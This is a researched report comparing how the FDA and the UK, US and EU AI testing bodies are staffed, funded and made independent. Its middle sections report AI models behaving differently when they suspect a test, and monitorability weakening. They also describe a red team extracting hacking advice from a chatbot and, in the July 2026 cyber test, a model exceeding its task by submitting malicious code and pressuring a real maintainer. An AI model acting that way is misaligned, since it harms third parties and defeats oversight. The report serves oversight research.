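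Several other measures would say more about quality:

- how many of the company's analyses reviewers reran, and whether the results differed
- how many substantive questions they sent to the company
- how often reviewers disagreed in writing with a decision, and how officials responded
- how often the FDA later added warnings or changed the dose

Researchers could start on the first of these now by comparing the FDA's published reviews from 2024 with those from 2026. The counts would need careful interpretation. An inexperienced reviewer may ask more questions than an expert, and written dissent may become rarer because employees fear for their jobs.

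The FDA appears to have stopped publishing its rejection letters, which are a useful source because they show what reviewers questioned (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

Safety problems take much longer to appear. Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs and found that the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. If that pattern holds, half of the first safety events among drugs approved at the end of 2025 will come after early 2030.

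Even then, one year's approvals may be too few to show whether weaker reviews led to more safety events. At the rate in that study, about 17 of the 53 products approved in 2025 will eventually have a safety event. If weaker reviews raised that number by a quarter, to 21, researchers could not easily distinguish the increase from chance.

The consequences of staff losses can also be hard to detect, because if the FDA searches less thoroughly for side effects, it will find fewer, and its approvals will look safer than they are. The biologics center told Congress that it would miss a September 2025 deadline for a report on its safety monitoring system because it had lost staff.

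### Elsa, the AI assistant

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. It can summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code. Makary promoted it as a way to speed up reviews.

The following month, current and former employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Some found it useful for meeting notes and email, but they could not rely on it for scientific work without checking its answers. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. Makary said staff did not have to use it.

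An invented study is a serious problem in drug review, where a reviewer may have to defend each statement to a company. If checking a summary takes as long as reading the original, the tool saves no time. But the complaints are about a tool from mid-2025. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the complaints are weak evidence about what an assistant could do for reviewers now.

Staff hours per review offer an early but crude test of whether Elsa helps reviewers. The average time for a full review of a biologic or a drug with a new active ingredient rose from 7,718 staff hours to 7,849 in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA. Elsa had been available for only four months of that year, and the figure is a three-year average, so it could hardly have shown a benefit yet. A later fall in hours would also be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the tool was helping reviewers or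 that they were checking less.

### National priority vouchers

Makary also tried to speed up reviews with the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, announced in June 2025. A company with a voucher would get a decision one to two months after filing, instead of the usual 10 to 12. It would submit its manufacturing data and draft label early. A team from several FDA offices would read the evidence and then meet for a day to discuss it.

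The FDA awarded the first nine vouchers in October 2025 and six more in November. It approved the first product under the program, an antibiotic, in December and the third in March 2026, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

To fit the hours of an average full review into two months, the FDA would need about 23 people working on it full time. Reviewers can do some of the reading before the formal filing, and a familiar antibiotic needs less work than a new kind of drug. Still, because the agency has lost a fifth of its staff, it would have to take most of those people from other companies' applications.

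Critics objected at least as much to how the FDA chose the recipients. Only American companies could apply, some criteria were not directly related to patient benefit, and a political appointee helped make the selections, according to BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security*. A company could qualify by lowering its prices or moving manufacturing to the United States. These aims may be worthwhile, but they are unrelated to whether a drug works, and they give the government a reason to want a particular application to succeed.

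FDA employees themselves feared that the program was becoming politicized, according to a STAT News report relayed by Al-Faruque (2025) in *This Week*. Sutter (2026) reported in *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says* that Pazdur went further in January 2026, saying that the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had been breached. Pazdur had just left the agency after a short and unhappy time running the drug center, but he had seen the agency's decisions firsthand.

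Outsiders could not easily check these claims. The selection process remained unclear, and the FDA did not answer several inquiries for BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, also noted doubts about the program's legal basis in *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. BioSpace reported that patient, industry and trade groups asked for a pause at a public session in June 2026. In a letter published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), opponents warned that the short timeline endangered consumers.

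Makary defended the vouchers as a reward for a select group of companies that had agreed to make drugs more affordable, manufacture them in the United States or address an unmet health need (FDA, 2025). His defense did not address concerns about rushed reviews or political influence. By November 2026, six months after Diamantas took over from Makary, the agency had quietly shelved the program, according to Liu.

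## The UK AI Security Institute: expert testers without legal powers

While the FDA was struggling to replace its reviewers, the British government was expanding a team to test the most powerful AI models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) at a summit in November 2023. This government research organization tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before their public release. Unlike the FDA, which can refuse to let a company sell a drug, the institute cannot stop a release, and developers give it access voluntarily.

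### Staff, pay and money

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star, gave a total of roughly 100 employees in May, presumably excluding the non-technical teams. The FDA's drug and biologics centers employ about 60 times as many people, but they handle well over a hundred original applications a year, while the institute deals mainly with a few developers.

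The institute's budget is £66 million (about $88 million) a year. That is almost six times the budget of CAISI, its US counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Testers need computing power because a single attack on a model's safeguards may involve thousands of automated questions.

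Taxpayers fund the institute, so it does not depend on fees as the FDA does. The October package included up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models, but the credits go to a separate biosecurity laboratory.

The British civil service normally pays its digital and data specialists according to a standard framework, but the institute can go outside it by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. The institute's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (August 2026) gives the full pay range.

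| Level | Base pay | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level the allowance makes up almost half of the salary. But £145,000 is only about $195,000, and many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". The FDA had a milder version of this problem in the 1990s, when companies hired away its new reviewers at double the pay. For the most sought-after AI researchers, companies pay at least ten times as much as the institute, so it has to rely on people willing to earn much less for a while.

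Other civil service rules still apply. Applicants for the advertised job take a work test, go through four rounds of interviews and need security clearance. To get clearance, they should normally have lived in the UK for five years, which presumably excludes many people who work for AI companies in California.

### What the senior staff bring, and what they risk

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister. She became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, the interim director until this year, had been the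 chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now run the institute.

People who have built these models know where safeguards tend to be weak. They can also tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because somebody set up the test badly. Few civil servants had either skill in 2023, so a government that needed this expertise had to get most of it from the industry or from the universities that train its staff.

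The risk is that testers share the outlook of the companies they test, or hope to work for them later. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The sale cost him a large potential gain, since the company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. Selling removed his financial conflict, but no similar step can remove a tester's interest in a future job.

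Some of the politicians and advisers around the institute have moved to the industry. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the role. In September 2026, in a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, moving to a lobbying job at Anthropic. Neither case is much evidence about the people who run the tests. A count of where former testers go, like the one Bien and Prasad made for the FDA's cancer drug reviewers, would be more useful.

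The aducanumab case suggests that working closely with a company can influence reviewers more than job prospects do. The institute's testers also work closely with companies, helping them strengthen their safeguards. But the institute does not approve models, so its staff do not help a company make its case for approval and then judge that case, as the FDA neurologists did. According to The Star, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is some evidence against capture, though outsiders cannot compare the published findings with the ones it keeps private.

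### What happens in a pre-release test

A developer gives the institute access to a model before release. The testers may use it with its normal safeguards on, to test the safeguards, or with some of them off, to test its capabilities. According to The Star, they do not learn how the company trained it. The institute, however, describes "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both accounts could be true if developers discuss their methods but hold back the details.

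The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team measures how well a model can hack, work for long periods without help and carry out AI research. It builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. A red team plays the part of attackers and tries to defeat the model's safeguards. Other researchers study chemical and biological risks, the model's influence on people's opinions, and whether it behaves as its developer intended.

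The institute can work quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

That spring the institute also reported on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. A long attack is a harder test than a set of separate puzzles because the model has to get through every step. If it had a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, with no second chances, it would complete 3 percent of its attempts (0.9 to the power of 32). To complete half of them, it would need about a 98 percent chance at each step. A real company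 may still be harder to attack, since its staff could notice the intruder.

In another test, the red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours of work. This gives OpenAI a rough idea of what an expert attacker would need, but little idea of how long an amateur would take. Developers publicly acknowledge some of this work. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, a related model, each list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered.

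The length of a full test is poorly documented. The six hours cover one attack on one set of safeguards, and the six days are counted from Anthropic's announcement, not from the start of testing. No law sets a review period for the institute's tests. The FDA's goal dates give its reviewers 6 or 10 months, but an AI developer chooses when to release its model, which determines how long the institute has to test it before the public gets it.

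The company receives the results directly. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. The institute also briefs ministers and works with the national security agencies. The public gets much less, mainly blog posts, research papers and whatever the developer puts in its system card. The institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and parts of government.

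Some of the institute's advice to ministers becomes public. On November 30, 2026, the government published a four-page letter from the institute's directors (the Prime Minister's Office's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026)). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

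### Testing a model and auditing the developer's file

Sunak told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute mostly runs its own tests on the companies' models rather than checking the companies' test results.

The institute's testers run new experiments, whereas an FDA reviewer reanalyzes the company's own data. The testers can therefore find a danger that the developer never looked for, and they don't have to trust the developer's figures.

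But their results may not show what is wrong with those figures. Suppose a developer measures a dangerous ability in ten slightly different ways and publishes only the lowest score. The institute's test might produce a higher score, which would be a reason to ask questions. Someone would need the records of all ten measurements to find out whether the developer had picked its lowest score or had used different tools from the institute's.

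An auditor would also want to know whether the developer tested the same version it released, and how it concluded from the test results that the model was safe. Some risks arise before release, when a company's own staff use a new model. The institute can't assess those risks by testing a model it receives only shortly before launch.

The institute appears to do little auditing of developers' evaluation files. It describes its work as testing, research, grants and advice to policymakers, and does not mention such audits. It may read parts of the files in private, since it says its access helps it support developers' safety decisions. However, it has no legal right to a complete file, and no equivalent of the rule that forbids drug companies from omitting pertinent data.

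### Models that recognize a test

Testing works only if a model behaves during the test as it will in use. A drug's chemistry stays the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model may behave differently if it infers that it is being tested. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* described this problem in recent models. In 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

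This could reduce the evidence that testers get from their runs. If they run a test 500 times, the model never misbehaves, and every run is informative, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.6 percent. If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of the runs, only 20 runs are free of suspicion, and those can rule out only rates above about 14 percent at the same confidence level.

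This is close to the worst case, because it excludes every run in which the model suspected a test. A model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. But a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it in the reasoning that testers can read, and then even the 20 runs are less informative than they look.

Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, so that they can block a harmful step in time. In the same report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected.

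Hiring more testers would not solve this. Skilled staff can make tests more realistic and compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use. But the records of ordinary use belong to the developer, so the comparison requires the kind of access an auditor would have.

### The July 2026 cyber test

Realistic tests carry risks. In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. The institute gave the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the model went beyond its task and acted against real people. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

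The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It had resumed most of its testing by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Its researchers knew a great deal about AI, but running hazardous experiments safely is a separate skill, and the need for real-time monitoring suggests that the institute had not been watching its most dangerous tests closely enough.

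The pause also came at a bad time. In early September a government spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Because the pause was in effect, the testing presumably left out the riskiest cyber work.

The institute then replayed the scenario to learn why the model had behaved this way, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described the scenario as a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

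Cutting a test off from the internet protects outsiders but can make the test easier for a model to recognize, so the institute now has to balance the two effects.

### Access that others can withdraw

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that developers trust the institute because of it. The blogger tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, calls the institute their "trusted partner" for evaluating dangerous capabilities. A company that cooperates willingly can share a model early and discuss its weaknesses frankly, without lawyers arguing over what the law requires. The six-day turnaround on Mythos and the expanded research partnership the institute has agreed with Google DeepMind support this view.

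The arrangement can easily fail. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved organizations without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American bodies had access. Google DeepMind had also not provided Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release in 2025, so the Financial Times was not quite right to call Mythos 5.1 the first major model kept from the institute before launch, a description reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

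Anthropic's decision may not have been entirely its own. Later in September, news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. An official's explanation was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In June the US government had already ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, including Mythos 5 (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, so that order cannot have shut it out for long.

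The Trump administration dropped its request in October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models but warned that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Access did resume, since the institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

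Critics want the government to stop relying on companies' goodwill. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for keeping that promise is much stronger now that models can find thousands of new security flaws. The chair of the Commons science committee also asked ministers in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

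A law would help with some of these problems. It could require developers to submit any model they sell in Britain, hand over the full evaluation file and respond to the findings. But it would probably not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organizations at the time. A British law also could not easily overrule a US government order to a company based in California.

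The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. In 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the institute lost access to closed models, it could still study open-weight ones, but its warnings would come months late.

Dependence on access could affect the institute's judgment much as dependence on fees could affect the FDA's. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, so the directors have a reason to criticize gently or in private. There is no direct evidence that they have done so, and the November letter to the prime minister was blunt. But outsiders have few ways to check. Even the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which asked to meet the institute in July 2026, waited almost two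 months for an answer, as its chair complained in a letter to de Zoete (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess.

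## The US center for testing AI models: strong staff, little money, political control

Britain's testers depend on foreign companies for access to models and, as the dispute of September 2026 showed, on a foreign government too. Most of the leading developers are based in the same country as the American center that does similar work, and the center has some of the best technical staff in Washington. But it has much less money than the British testers, and in 2026 the White House removed its director, halted its public reports and largely ignored it when deciding what to do about the models the center tests. The center's core budget comes from taxes, so its experience helps show whether public funding keeps a reviewer independent.

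The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus toward national security and foreign models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered the whole executive branch to use his term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The latest name therefore probably has nothing to do with the center's work.

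### What arrives and who tests it

Developers voluntarily give the center their most capable models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the center's agreements with developers allow testing in classified facilities.

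The center's official mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It includes no power to demand a model or a document, or to stop a release. The center is also charged with protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so the same small staff is supposed to find flaws in American models and help American companies sell them.

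The center has six teams. Four test models for hacking ability, chemical and biological skills, general capabilities, and weaknesses that let an attacker take control of an AI agent. A fifth studies how people use AI in real settings, and the sixth manages relations with developers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety. Employees must be American citizens, which rules out many AI researchers who live in the United States. In December 2025 the center offered research scientists between $120,579 and $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The top of that range is close to the top salary at UK AISI.

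NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, gives no headcount and says none of the six teams is hiring. Transformer reported in the summer that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the US center, which would put the US center at around 30 people.

The center's staff can work fast. On July 23, 2026, the center and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. They gave it 41 security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choice on the target machine. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts. The strongest American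 models averaged 28.5 steps.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) discloses the limits of these results. The simulated network had no defenders, and the estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists considers the center's work rigorous.

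There is less public evidence that the center's work changes what developers do. The OpenAI and Anthropic system cards that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none found by the American center, according to Transformer. The center may have reported its findings privately, or through classified channels that developers could not mention in a system card.

### Ten, fifteen or twenty-seven million dollars

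Published figures for the center's budget differ because they count different things. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for the center, according to a letter from House members published by ARI (2026). The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. It spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, adding $5 million a year and bringing its 2026 total to $15 million. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion.

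Comparisons with Britain also vary because some use the first figure and others use the second. UK AISI's budget is almost six times $15 million but almost nine times $10 million.

The loan covered spending only until September 30, 2026, so the center's budget would fall by a third without new money. In November an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), still put the budget at $10 million a year, enough to pay for fewer than three average FDA reviews of a new drug.

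The requested increase for the center would come while total funding for NIST's laboratories fell by about 14 percent. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show a drop from $843.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $729.2 million under the request, or $725.4 million in the House's version.

### What an adequate center would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants a larger center, listed the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned to the center and estimated how many people each would need. It based its estimates on conversations with people at leading AI testing organizations and on comparisons with bodies such as UK AISI.

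The cost of each employee starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The think tank multiplied this by 1.8, roughly NIST's own ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, to get about $350,000. It then added 10 percent for other overheads, and on top of that another 10 percent for contractors and grants and 8 percent for computing:

- $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000 per employee

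Dividing each budget by this figure gives a rough idea of the staff it could support.

| Annual budget | What it represents | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus loan | 33 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" center | 57 |
| $27 million | Fiscal 2027 request | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" center | 185 |

The result for $15 million is close to the headcount implied by Transformer's comparison, so the cost per employee seems realistic.

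The limited center could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write simple standards, but it would have little time for industry or other governments. The equipped center could do all its assigned tasks, including more frequent tests and closer work with the intelligence agencies. The largest item in the equipped center's budget is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and following developments in AI would cost $13.7 million.

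Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high and others too low. Using one salary for everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. People who test AI for a living may also overestimate how many testers a government needs. But the think tank assumes that a test can go many years without major changes. That looks optimistic, since four publicly released closed models had already completed the 32-step attack by July, and the best of them succeeded in 7 out of 10 attempts. Once the leading models nearly always succeed, the center will need a harder test to tell them apart.

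The estimate also includes no separate amount for auditing developers' evaluation records, because the Action Plan tasks it covers do not include such audits. Even with $84 million, the center would mostly test models, and it would need more staff to check a full safety file the way FDA reviewers do.

Officials broadly agree that the center needs more money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte said it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration could provide some of this money without waiting for Congress, because NIST's leaders have considerable freedom to move laboratory funds. Raising the center's funding from $27 million to $84 million would take about 8 percent of the laboratory budget requested for 2027.

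### Three leaders and a halt to reports

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center. The White House removed Burns four days later, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". There can be good reasons to keep people from overseeing their former employers, but a rule against such conflicts would also have applied to the former OpenAI team leader who remained head of AI safety.

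Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*), took over the center in late April. On May 5 the center announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which replaced older ones. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements and gave no reason.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials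 thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story. The center would keep testing models for the government.

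Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker, but the center could leave out the dangerous details and still publish its general findings. In a letter on June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the center publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

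Also in June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off foreign nationals' access. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what one of the models could do, and the center seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But the results apparently had little effect on the decision, which, according to Transformer, came out of a struggle for influence among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, while Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company to restore access.

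The center had an equally small part when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. The government had in effect begun to decide who could use new models, but it gave the center's experts, who could test those models, no formal role in the decision. An FDA official can overrule the agency's reviewers, as happened with aducanumab, but at least has to act on a file that the reviewers have assessed in writing.

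Fall resigned on July 20 after three months. Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only in June, took charge temporarily. The department promised to announce a new director in the coming weeks, according to Quartz (2026), but the center still had no permanent head in November.

On August 4 the White House talked to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others about a framework for evaluating models, but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies therefore know more than the public about how the government intends to judge their models. The FDA also negotiates in private with the companies it regulates, but the law requires it to publish minutes and the final terms.

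By November White House officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices. The Associated Press attributed this to two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current employees. Formally, the center still reports to the director of NIST.

### What the center still publishes

The Associated Press was not quite right when it also wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's publication list includes three assessments of individual models since the halt: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The center has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform a task.

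All three assessed models are Chinese. The center took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and found that its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison, and the Kimi K3 report gives the key results for the strongest of them only as averages.

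The halt may have changed less than the news reports suggest. The assessments that the center published earlier in Trump's second term covered models from DeepSeek, which is also a Chinese company. The last test of an American model on the list appears to be a joint one with the British institute in late 2024, under Biden. The order to stop may therefore have blocked planned reports, or it may only have confirmed the center's existing practice.

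Each of the center's assessments of Chinese models may be accurate, but together they give a one-sided picture. A reader can learn from them that a Chinese model will help write an attack on software, but not how easily someone could get an American model to do the same. The omission matters more because American models are the most capable and far fewer outsiders can examine them. Anybody can download GLM-5.2 and check the center's results, but only the developer and a few invited testers can examine an unreleased OpenAI model with its safeguards off.

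### Political control or political support

Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House will politicize the center's findings, or soften them to please technology companies. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The hopeful reading has some support. When the center was at a distance from the White House, the people who decided what to do about Mythos largely ignored it. A tester whose results reach Wiles or Bessent directly might have more influence than one who reports through NIST. There is less reason to credit the new arrangement with bringing in money. The administration requested the $27 million before the reporting change and before the release of Mythos, and the center can't spend it until Congress approves it.

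The evidence for political interference is that the White House removed one director after four days and its officials restricted what the center could publish. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But officials who can suppress a result don't need to change it, and employees who saw what happened to Burns have a reason to be careful about what they write. Interference through an informal reporting line is harder to detect because it may leave no record. Congress had the same difficulty when it tried to reconstruct the FDA's unrecorded calls with Biogen.

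Taxpayers' money kept the center from depending on developers for its budget, but it did not prevent these problems, because politicians still controlled the center's money, leadership and publications. Business leaders also helped to shape the decision on Anthropic's models by going to the president's advisers, so a company with access to the White House may not need to influence the testers.

User fees would not have solved the problem either. In 2025 the FDA had a large balance of fee money but still could not replace its reviewers, because the president had frozen hiring. Legal duties seem to give better protection. A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its reviews of new drugs, but the agency appears to have stopped releasing its rejection letters, which it had begun to publish routinely and voluntarily. Everything the center published about American models was also voluntary.

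### Bills to write the center into law

No statute sets out the center's present responsibilities, so an administration can change the center's name, tasks or leader as it likes. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the center a legal basis. The House science committee considered the bill in the last week of June 2026. Some members wanted to authorize closer to $100 million, but a House rule limited the bill to $20 million. At IFP's cost per employee, $20 million would support about 44 people, fewer than the limited center needs.

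Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the center do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". More secure funding and a legal mandate would also help it recruit. But as Transformer describes it, the bill would not require developers to submit their models. A legal basis alone also would not stop the White House from choosing a pliable director or keeping results private. A duty to publish a summary of each test within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed, would address what happened in June more directly.

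Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million and move the center out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The center would license and supervise private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats thought that part too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. In the summer, Obernolte and Trahan were trying to pass parts of it separately.

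Some members of the science committee would go further and move the center to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and a bad test result can hurt an American company. The Energy Department has experience with national security work and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only commission a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into its own agency within Commerce. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

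## The EU AI Office: legal powers and a staffing gap

Developers can lawfully turn down the British and American testers but not the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against companies offering general-purpose AI models in Europe. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes the office as the sole supervisor of such models across the EU. The office can demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. But only a few dozen people do the technical work, and the office has struggled to hire more.

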